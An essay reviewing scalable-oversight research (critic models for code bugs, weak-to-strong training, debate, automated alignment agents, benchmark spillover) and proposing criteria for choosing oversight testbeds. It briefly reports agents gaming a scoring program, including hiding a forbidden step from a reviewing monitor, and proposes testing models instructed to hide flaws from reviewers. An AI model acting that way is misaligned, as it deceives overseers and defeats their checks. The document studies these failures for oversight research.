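At OpenAI, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues described questions about unread stories as a "toy setting" in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). They wrote that this setting had been invaluable for early research, but that methods now had to work in realistic conditions. They chose computer code because it was one of the most economically important uses of AI models. Their data came from the questions and answers that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT, limited to answers written mostly in Python.

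"LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs" extended the critiques work of Saunders and colleagues to coding, where answers take longer to check. Evaluating a topic-based summary took about 10 minutes, while reviewing one of ChatGPT's coding answers took a median of about 50. The reviewers reported a median of five years' experience with Python but sometimes didn't know the libraries involved. In one example, a program should refuse to open any file outside a certain folder. ChatGPT's code checks whether the file's path starts with the folder's path, which looks sensible but can be bypassed. The critic model pointed this out and suggested a safer check.

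A labeller who can't find the bugs in a program also can't tell which critique of it is best. The team's solution was to have contractors plant the bugs themselves:

1. A contractor edits a program that ChatGPT wrote so that it contains a subtle bug, and writes down what is wrong.
2. The contractor asks an existing critic model to review the program three times. The bug should escape it at least once.
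3. The contractor compares several critiques of the altered program, already knowing one fault that a good critique should mention.
4. OpenAI trains a reward model on these comparisons, and trains the critic against it with PPO.

After the bugs are planted, the steps are the same as in the Reddit project, with critiques in place of summaries. Planting bugs turned out to be essential. Contractors agreed less often when comparing critiques of unaltered code, and critics trained only on those comparisons did much worse, even at finding bugs that nobody had planted.

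The critic, a model from the GPT-4 family, caught many more planted bugs than the reviewers did, and contractors preferred its critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time. On mistakes ChatGPT had made itself, they preferred model-written critiques 63% of the time. Results on planted errors can therefore make a method look better than it is. But the natural mistakes were also a biased sample, because people had already caught all of them. They were easier to find than the planted bugs and usually less serious.

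The critic also invented bugs, and a longer critique contains more of both kinds. McAleese and colleagues generated 28 candidate critiques for each program and chose the one with the highest value of

reward model's score + λ × number of passages criticised

When developers raise the setting λ, they favour longer critiques, which catch more real bugs but raise more false alarms. Reviewers working with the critic invented fewer bugs than the critic alone and found about as many real ones. But nobody knew which balance would give the best training data. OpenAI's team considered it too expensive to find out by collecting data and training a separate policy for each value of λ. They assumed that catching more bugs would lead to better policies, but acknowledged that a critic could also introduce consistent errors of its own. The 2022 critiques project had left the same question open.

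McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers, mostly not code, that a labeller had rated flawless. People then reviewed the answers in which the critic reported a problem, and 24% of those reviews led to a substantially lower rating. When a second labeller checked flawless-rated answers without the critic, only 6% received a rating that low. A tool that finds such mistakes improves a company's training data whether or not it helps to supervise dangerous systems. The researchers noted that strong bug detection could also help attackers.

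### A small model as the supervisor

These projects needed a great deal of paid labour. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) replaced the human supervisor with a small model. They fine-tuned it on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels, including the mistaken ones. The small model represents people, and the large one represents a system that surpasses them.

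Burns and colleagues, also at OpenAI, listed several advantages of their method. It gives results quickly and can be tested with any pair of models on almost any task. If it succeeded, developers could immediately use it to align current models with less human supervision. They tried it on 22 standard language benchmarks, on chess puzzles, and on the comparisons that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward model.

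Their measure was the share of the performance gap that the large model recovers:

(student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

The student is the large model trained on labels from the small model, its supervisor. The ceiling is the accuracy the large model reaches when trained on correct labels instead. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling.

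On the language benchmarks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when its supervisor was a GPT-2-level model, and nearly 80% when the training also rewarded it for confident predictions that contradicted the supervisor's labels. On chess puzzles, students recovered over 40% of the gap when the supervisor was not much smaller than they were, and almost none with the smallest supervisors. A chain of models, each training a somewhat larger one, worked better than a single large step.

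Students did worst on the ChatGPT comparisons, usually recovering about 10% of the gap and rarely more than 20%. This is the task closest to the summarization work. Burns and colleagues concluded that plain RLHF would probably not be enough to align superhuman models.

The same formula gives a rough comparison with the experiments that helped supervisors instead of replacing them. In Bowman and colleagues' experiment, individual participants using the assistant closed about 55% of the gap to the experts on exam questions and 63% on the timed stories. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, debate closed about 62% of the gap between model judges and a model that could read the story. These figures depend heavily on the ceilings, and the expert score for the exam questions was a guess about how a committee of specialists would do.

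A small model also makes different mistakes from a person. Large models were bad at copying a smaller model's errors, which helped them surpass it, but future models trained on vast amounts of human writing may imitate human errors much more easily. Burns and colleagues also pointed out that their large models' original training data included examples of people doing these tasks well, so a little supervision could bring out an existing ability. No such examples will exist for tasks that only a superhuman system can do.

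### Choices since 2025

Debate has remained a common subject, but newer studies have changed the question or the judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tests whether debate gives a weaker judge better labels for training a stronger model, compared with consultancy or with judging the answer alone. The judge sees the problem and the proposed answer, and in a debate it also sees a critic's argument. This setup is closer to RLHF than choosing between two answers about a story. The paper also describes a 2025 study of four oversight games: debate, the party game Mafia, finding a hidden backdoor in code, and a wargame. Debate worked best for a given difference in ability, but all four worked less well as the overseen system grew stronger.

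*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) is based on real expertise and studies debates about ten scientific and technological discoveries. Judges sometimes know the answer already, and AI judges may have seen it in their training data, so the study compares their accuracy after a debate with their beliefs beforehand. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. It also rose on related subtopics, from 50.6% to 58.4%, which the study describes as a transfer of the benefit. But the p-value for that gain is 1.0, so it could easily be chance. Human judges were still wrong more than 40% of the time after a debate, which would make them poor supervisors.

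Weak AI judges may do better when models collaborate than when they debate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models work through their disagreement step by step instead of trying to win. Compared with debate, this raised the weakest judge's accuracy by 6.3% on average but lowered that of two stronger judges by 3.7% and 2.8%. The evidence is limited because the comparison covers only one pair of models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, but it suggests that a method's success depends on how weak a supervisor the experimenters choose.

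Anthropic's work on automated alignment research moved away from tasks that are hard to judge. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to train faults such as deception, flattery and leaking private information out of other models. They chose ten faults that already had public tests, partly for safety. Bowkis and others had argued that automated researchers are dangerous on tasks where flawed human judgment would let their errors through, and this study used the tests to determine whether a method worked.

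Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a method and train a small model for about half an hour, and a separate program scored the result on three to five tests. For each test, the program calculated the fraction of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score that the method had closed. It then took the geometric mean of these fractions, so an agent could not succeed by doing well on some tests and ignoring others. If a method closes 90% of the gap on two tests and none on a third, its ordinary average is 60% but its geometric mean is zero.

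The top-ranked method for each of the ten faults also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues paid 28 experienced researchers $150 an hour for ideas, while an agent cost about $4 an hour. On all seven faults for which the researchers offered ideas, the best agent's method beat the best human idea, taking 6.4 hours on average to do so. The comparison favours the agents because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' score was the best of about 150 noisy attempts.

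Agents still needed supervision even when the tests were good. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 agent runs and excluded those runs. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. Others built training data that imitated the test or hid a forbidden step from the model that reviewed their code. The true rate of cheating could be higher, because the monitoring may have missed some cases.

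The commercial use is immediate. In an early trial, agents built on Claude Sonnet 5 trained an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8 with about 2,400 examples, and the resulting model came close to the released model's scores on the ten faults. Published training recipes use hundreds or thousands of times more data at this stage, but they aim at much more than these faults.

### Who still uses summaries

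Researchers still find the Reddit posts convenient for testing preference training, but summaries have a smaller place in oversight research. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* uses the posts to train a strong model under a weak one, but it also uses Anthropic's collection of chat preferences. On that collection, the weak model learns from about 34,000 human comparisons, a fifth of the total, and labels the rest. Chen and colleagues studied ten faults, including claims that a given source does not support, which labellers also looked for in summaries in 2019. These few experiments cannot show how common summaries are in the field.

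Switching from summaries to multiple-choice questions about stories made results easier to score. Researchers could hide a long text from the judge in either task, but a summary can be accurate and still dwell on the wrong events, and readers of the same novel may rate it differently. A multiple-choice question has one right answer, and once readers have established it, later experiments can reuse it. However, the switch also removed the open-ended judgment that had made summarization a fair test of human feedback.

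### Hidden texts, planted errors and expert answers

*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, explains why oversight methods are hard to test. They are meant for tasks that people struggle to evaluate, so people also struggle to tell whether the methods worked. Experimenters get around this by arranging for somebody to know an answer that the supervisor does not. The judgments of commercial value below apply to the task, not the oversight method.

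| Experiment | Supervisor | Source of the right answer | Commercial value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowman and colleagues | People without the knowledge or the time | Published answer keys | Low |
| Khan and colleagues | People or models that cannot see the story | Earlier readers of the story | Low |
| McAleese and colleagues | Paid code reviewers | The person who planted or first caught the bug | High |
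| Burns and colleagues | A smaller model | Benchmark answers, chess solutions, labellers' choices | High for the ChatGPT comparisons, otherwise low |
| Chen and colleagues | Automatic tests and a monitoring model | The tests themselves | High |

Researchers who want to know whether a lay person can catch the mistakes in an AI-written summary of a drug trial could withhold the trial report from her and let two models argue about what it says. This is easy to run, and the researchers can settle any dispute by reading the report. But her ignorance is artificial, since she might understand the report if they let her read it. The dispute also has to be about something that a debater can quote. If the summary is misleading because the trial was badly designed, there may be no quotation that reveals it.

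Researchers could give a reviewer a report and plant an error in its summary, for example by changing a dose from 5 milligrams to 50, so that they know exactly what she should find. But models may make mistakes that nobody would think of planting. A planted error is also usually in one place, whereas McAleese and colleagues warned that a complex bug may be spread across many lines of a program. The researchers would also need some unaltered summaries to see how often she reports an error that isn't there.

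The third option is to have cardiologists mark the summaries after the judge has evaluated them. Her ignorance and the model's mistakes are then both real, so this option is the closest of the three to the situation that worries oversight researchers. It is also the most expensive. Published expert answers cost less, but a model may have seen them in training, which can make it look more capable than it is. Specialists also disagree, and some of their disagreement will look like error on her part. The method only works while specialists know more than the model. Burns and colleagues used correct labels in their experiment, but noted that nobody will have them for tasks that people cannot evaluate.

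## A procedure for choosing an oversight testbed

The eight checks below are based on what earlier teams discovered too late. Most take a few days and need no training run, so a team whose task fails one can change the task before paying for most of its labels.

### Name the failure

A project should start by stating, in one sentence, who approves what bad work and why they don't notice the problem. For example, a doctor approves a summary that leaves out a side effect because she has not read the trial report. Different causes need different remedies. A supervisor who is short of time needs a faster way to check the evidence, but more time wouldn't help one who can't understand it.

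The team should then check whether anything else in the experiment could cause the same failure. The books project would not have passed this check, because splitting the books made up for the models' short context windows as well as the labellers' lack of reading time. With texts that fit in the model's context window but were too long for the labellers to read, the labellers' lack of time would have been the only cause.

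### Find a better judge

A testbed needs judges who can tell, for at least a sample of outputs, when the supervisor was wrong. Before collecting labels, the team can have two such judges mark the same 50 outputs separately. If they often disagree about which outputs are bad, the team has no reliable standard for testing supervisors. The judges should not come from the pool that supplies the training labels. In 2019, workers from one company both supplied the labels and judged the outputs, and their ratings did not reveal that the policy was copying.

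The sample also has to be large enough. The researchers who exposed the copying checked 30 summaries per dataset and found 26 of the policy's Reddit summaries accurate, so the true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from 70% to 95%. Thirty checks were enough to separate the policy from a supervised model with 8 accurate summaries, but would not have been enough to rank two good policies. Estimating a rate to within about 5 points takes around 400 checks.

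### Run the crudest baseline

The 2019 policy lost to lead-3, which copies an article's first three sentences. Lead-3 needs no training, so the team could have tried it on the first day. They would have found that labellers preferred the copied sentences to the human-written references, a sign that something was wrong with the references or the labellers.

Accuracy alone is misleading when most of the work under review is sound. If one code change in ten has a serious bug, a reviewer who approves every change is right 90% of the time. The team should therefore report both the share of bad changes that reviewers reject and the share of good changes they approve. A reviewer who approves everything scores 0% on the first and 100% on the second, for an average of 50%, which is the expected score from tossing a coin.

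### Compare labellers with researchers

Raw agreement rates are hard to compare between tasks, so the team should correct them for guessing:

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A team needs to know how often labellers agree with one another, how often researchers agree with one another, and how often labellers agree with researchers. If labellers agree with one another more than with the researchers, as they did on summaries in 2019, they may be using the same shortcut. Ziegler and colleagues had five labellers answer each of 5% of the queries, but repeated answers from one pool only measure how consistent the pool is. They also gave the labelling company about 100 example comparisons of their own. To measure agreement with the researchers, a team could hold back some examples like these and mix them, unmarked, into the labellers' ordinary work.

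On specialist subjects the researchers may judge no better than the labellers. The better judge from the earlier step should then take their place.

### Check that people fail alone and that the model can help

In a first trial, supervisors look for faults without help in outputs that the better judge has already marked. If they catch nearly every fault, the task cannot show whether an oversight method works. Summarizing Reddit posts would probably fail this test, but OpenAI's labellers found only 27% of the planted flaws on their own, so they had room to improve.

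A second trial checks whether the model is capable enough. Christiano expected debate and decomposition to work on models that were about a hundred times too small, and a team can guard against this mistake by having people play the model's part first. In a trial of decomposition, someone who has read a chapter would answer the supervisor's questions about it. If the supervisor still misjudges the book, a stronger model probably won't make the method work. If people succeed in the role and the model doesn't, the team can shelve the project until a better model is available.

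Shelving a testbed can leave researchers unprepared. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes an "evidence dilemma", in which researchers have to prepare for severe harms before they have clear evidence of the capabilities that could cause them. But a researcher who had done early work on human feedback argued in an online debate that work needing stronger models can often wait, because the easy discoveries will still be there later and researchers tend to overvalue being the first to make them. Waiting makes most sense when only the model is missing. A team that also needs specialist judges can start recruiting and training them right away.

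### Estimate the spillover with a questionnaire

The estimate includes whether a method would soon have been developed without the project, and how much the project improves safety beyond what more capable models would bring anyway.

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, ask safety researchers to improve the balance between safety and general capabilities, such as accuracy and reasoning on typical tasks. If a method raises a model's safety score from 50 to 60 and leaves its capability score at 50, it has improved the balance. If both scores rise from 50 to 60, the method may only have made the model more intelligent, which can help or harm safety. Researchers should therefore measure a method's effect on their safety goal and then on ordinary tests of ability, and the most cautious should aim for no gain on those tests.

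Hendrycks and Mazeika use human feedback on tasks such as summarization as an example of spillover. They argue that because users prefer smarter models, training on users' task preferences makes models more intelligent in general. They suggest training instead on lasting human values such as friendship and knowledge. That would avoid some spillover, but it would not help a supervisor decide whether a summary is accurate.

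Their paper includes a questionnaire. Four of its questions bear directly on spillover:

- Does the work advance a task that capabilities researchers usually study?
- Does it help with general goals, such as following clear instructions or being informative?
- Does general intelligence or education strongly predict the ability in question?
- Does the work improve safety along with, or by means of, other capabilities?

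For Reddit summaries, the answer is yes to the first, second and fourth questions and probably yes to the third. In a worked example, Hendrycks and Mazeika answer no to all four for adversarial training, which trains an image classifier on pictures altered to fool it. The method makes classifiers less accurate on ordinary pictures and costs more to run, and they note that this is why most real-world image classifiers don't use it. Low spillover can thus mean that few people adopt a method.

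Another question is whether an approach depends on expert supervision or human reliability. Any project that studies human supervisors does, so the answer can't help a team choose between two such projects. Hendrycks and Mazeika warn that no single answer is decisive.

### Estimate the spillover by correlation

In *Safetywashing*, Richard Ren and colleagues, who include Hendrycks and Mazeika, replace such judgments with a measurement. They ask whether models that are better at everything also score better on a given safety benchmark. The method has three parts:

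1. Collect the scores of many models on 12 standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, and rescale each test to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1.
2. Find the weighted combination of the 12 tests that varies most between models, known as the first principal component. Each model's value on it is its capabilities score.
3. Rank the models by capabilities score and by the safety benchmark, and calculate how closely the two rankings match.

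In symbols, the capabilities score of model i is (B · PC₁)ᵢ, where B is the table of rescaled scores, with one row per model, and PC₁ is the list of weights. This single number captured about 71% of the variation among 26 chat models. The match between rankings is Spearman's correlation, which without ties is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose both lists rank five models in the same order, except that the second and third are swapped, as are the fourth and fifth. The squared differences add up to 4, so ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8.

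The team scored every benchmark so that higher means safer. A negative correlation therefore means that more capable models did worse.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Questions about long texts | 88.8% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Quality of chat answers, judged by a model | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science questions | 77.7% |
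| Chatbot Arena | People's votes between two chatbots | 62.1% |
| Calibration error on MMLU | Whether confidence matches accuracy | 20.1% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −87.5% |

Ren and colleagues treat a correlation with capability below 40% as low, while ordinary capability tests averaged 67.5%. About half the safety benchmarks they examined were highly correlated with capability, and they concluded that a company could present a larger model as progress in safety.

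QuALITY, the test that Bowman and colleagues and Khan and colleagues used to study oversight, has the highest correlation in the table. That correlation is based on how well models answer the questions themselves, whereas Khan and colleagues asked whether debate helps a judge who can't see the story more than a single adviser does. The high correlation is a good reason not to report QuALITY scores as safety progress, but a much weaker reason to drop the test from oversight experiments that compare methods on the same models.

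*Safetywashing* anticipates this reply and warns that agreements to hold the model constant tend to lapse. Early work on recognising corrupted images used measures that controlled for capability, but later work moved away from them. Ren and colleagues prefer measures that control for capability by design. Calibration shows why this matters. Suppose one model is 60% confident in every answer and right 60% of the time, and another is 90% confident and right 90% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the Brier score, a popular measure, adds a term equal to p(1 − p), which is 0.24 for the first model and 0.09 for the second, so the more accurate model appears better calibrated. The Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy on language models.

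An oversight team could have a model review the work of an equally capable model, so that improvements in the reviewer and in the model under review tend to cancel. In 2022, OpenAI found a gap between the flaws a model can detect and those it can describe, which is already a measure of this kind.

### Objections to both tools

In *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (2024), a forum post about the paper, adamk, Ren and colleagues argued that safety researchers should concentrate on problems that more capable models won't solve by themselves. One reader replied that the correlations describe past models more than they describe the benchmarks. Newer models are more capable and have usually had more safety training, which could produce a correlation by itself. A researcher could also lower the correlation by including more models with heavy safety training. In response, adamk accepted that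 the figures depend on the choice of models and may not last, but defended them as a practical starting point.

Another reader pointed out that a correlation does not show how much a score changes. If the weakest model scores 70 and the strongest 72, the correlation can be perfect, yet a targeted safety method could still change the score far more than greater capability does. The same writer conceded that the paper could have said this explicitly. The sample is also small. With 26 models, a measured correlation of 40% is compatible with a true value from about zero to nearly 70%, so the threshold cannot classify borderline cases.

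Success can also raise the correlation. adamk and colleagues hope for training techniques that make safety improve automatically with capability. If human feedback is such a technique, a high correlation for people's preferences may partly be a result of its success, and may mean that the problem now needs less attention, but it doesn't mean that the problem was a poor choice in 2019.

Christiano raised a more basic objection to the standard set by Hendrycks and Mazeika. He worried that it would produce a field that avoids any problem whose solution is useful, perhaps avoids engineering altogether, and then has trouble putting its ideas into practice. Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that safety researchers can work on plenty of neglected problems without advancing capabilities, and can use whatever capabilities other people develop. This answers the claim that safety researchers must build stronger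 models themselves, but it doesn't explain how they would get practical experience. The 2020 team knew how to train labellers because the 2019 team had seen its own labelling go wrong. Researchers can get some of that experience on tasks with little commercial value, as the Atari work showed, but customers' requests exposed problems that a narrow task had hidden.

A ratio can also mislead. One researcher said that a project yielding 10 units of safety and 1 of capability is better than one yielding 1 of safety and none of capability, though the second has the better ratio. He proposed subtracting the harm instead:

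safety progress − X × acceleration of AI

X is the harm of one unit of acceleration, measured in units of safety. The first project is worth 10 − X and the second is worth 1, so the first is better whenever X is below 9.

The researcher who favoured waiting for stronger models roughly estimated the harm, relative to the benefit, as A × B × C. A is safety researchers as a share of all AI researchers, which he put at 1% to 10%. B is how much they speed up capabilities compared with people who work on them directly, perhaps 10%. C is how many months of safety progress it takes to make up for AI arriving a month sooner, perhaps 10. The harm is then 1% to 10% of the benefit. He also guessed that ruling out 30% of safety topics would be at least two to four times as harmful as cutting all safety work by 30%.

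He thought critics disagreed with him mostly about B, which they often put at 100% or even 1,000%. At 100%, the harm is 10% to 100% of the benefit, and at 1,000% it equals or exceeds the benefit. For a task that customers already pay for, B is probably well above 10%, so B is the figure a team should estimate for its own project.

Other critics put C much higher. In one model, aligning advanced AI takes 1,000 person-years of research, and 100 of those fall into four chunks that each take 25 years no matter how many people work on them. If so, losing time does far more harm than losing labour. Nobody has shown that alignment research is structured this way. A commenter on the other side of the debate compared the demand for zero spillover to asking renewable energy researchers to prove that their work emits no carbon.

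The online post *differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* argues that problems that hold back safety research may also hold back AI in general. A team should therefore expect work on a good testbed to advance AI in general to some degree. The team can fill in the questionnaire in an afternoon, run its measure on ten or more models of different strength, and write down its estimate of B.

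### Decide what would end the project

The team should write down in advance a result that would make it stop. In the books project, more training on the upper levels of the tree made the large model worse, and the researchers could not settle on an explanation. If they had written beforehand that supervising the upper levels must produce better book summaries than supervising the lower levels alone, the result would have counted against the method, at least for models of that size.

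A team must be able to afford to check its stopping rule. "Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback" (2020) did not compare its method with training on human-written examples that took the same amount of labour to collect, because the comparison was too expensive. If a team can't afford the experiment that could prove it wrong, it should choose a cheaper task.

The stopping rule also needs a numerical threshold. For code review, a team might compare 400 reviews done with a critic model to 400 done without it, and stop if the critic raises the share of planted bugs that reviewers find by less than 10 percentage points. Chance alone typically shifts this difference by about 3.5 points. With 100 reviews on each side, the typical shift is about 7 points, so the team could not trust a measured gain of 10.

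### Reddit posts, books and a large code change

OpenAI gave spotting every bug in a codebase as an example of a task that people struggle to evaluate. The comparison below covers summarizing Reddit posts with 2020 models, summarizing whole books with 2021 models, and a present-day task in which a reviewer must decide whether to accept a large code change written by an AI system. A score of 2 means the task passes the step, 1 means it partly passes, and 0 means it fails. The scores are judgments, and other people might score several of them a point higher or lower.

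| Step | Reddit posts | Whole books | Large code change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named failure | 1: labellers reward what is easy to check, seen only afterwards | 1: the supervisor has not read the book, but neither can the model | 2: the reviewer approves a serious bug spread over many files |
| Better judge | 2: anyone who rereads the post carefully | 1: readers, at 12 hours a book | 1: whoever planted the bug, but natural bugs may stay hidden |
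| Crudest baseline | 2: copied sentences | 1: training on the lower levels alone did as well | 2: approve everything, or run the existing tests |
| Agreement | 2: good after training | 1: weaker on incoherent summaries | 1: weaker when nobody has planted a bug |
| People fail alone | 0: they can check the post | 2: they can't judge accuracy | 2: they miss many bugs |
| Model strong enough | 2 | 0 | 2: critic models already find bugs that people miss |
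| Low spillover | 1: the method reached products | 1: useful, but no product | 0: software companies want it now |
| Stopping rule | 1: clear, but too costly to check | 1: possible, but not set | 2: bugs found with and without help |

The totals are 11, 8 and 12 out of 16, but they matter less than the zeros. Reddit posts were good for learning how to train on human preferences, but they could not test scalable oversight because the supervisors didn't need help. Books posed the right problem, but the models were too weak for it. The code change fails only on spillover, which is a drawback to weigh but does not stop the experiment from working.

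The labelling time for 10,000 judgments depends on these assumptions:

- **Reddit posts:** 3 minutes per comparison, including reading the post. At that rate the 64,832 comparisons of 2020 would have taken about 3,200 hours, which fits the team's report of thousands.
- **Books, judged from the summaries one level down:** 12.5 minutes for a set of three comparisons, the middle of the range that the books team reported.
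- **Books, judged by people who have read them:** 12 hours of reading, then 5 minutes per comparison.
- **Code change:** 1,200 lines read at 400 lines an hour, then 5 minutes per judgment. Reviewing a single coding answer from ChatGPT took a median of 50 minutes, so 3 hours for a large change may be too low.

| Task | Hours, one judgment per reading | Hours, several judgments per reading |
|---|---|---|
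| Reddit posts | 500 | – |
| Books, from lower summaries | – | 690 (three per set) |
| Books, after reading them | 120,800 | 6,800 (twenty per book) |
| Code change | 30,800 | 3,800 (ten per change) |

At 1,800 working hours a year, 30,800 hours is 17 years of one programmer's time. Collecting ten judgments per reading cuts this to about two years, but those ten judgments are worth less than ten separate reviews because they all depend on one person's understanding of one change. Programmers also cost more than people who can rate a Reddit summary.

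The zero for spillover depends partly on which bugs the team studies. Product teams already have strong reason to catch accidental mistakes, so a safety team that does the same will mostly be helping them. They have less reason to study a model that hides a flaw on purpose and writes the rest of the change to distract the reviewer. A safety team could test this by instructing a model to hide a flaw and checking whether reviewers with a critic model find it.
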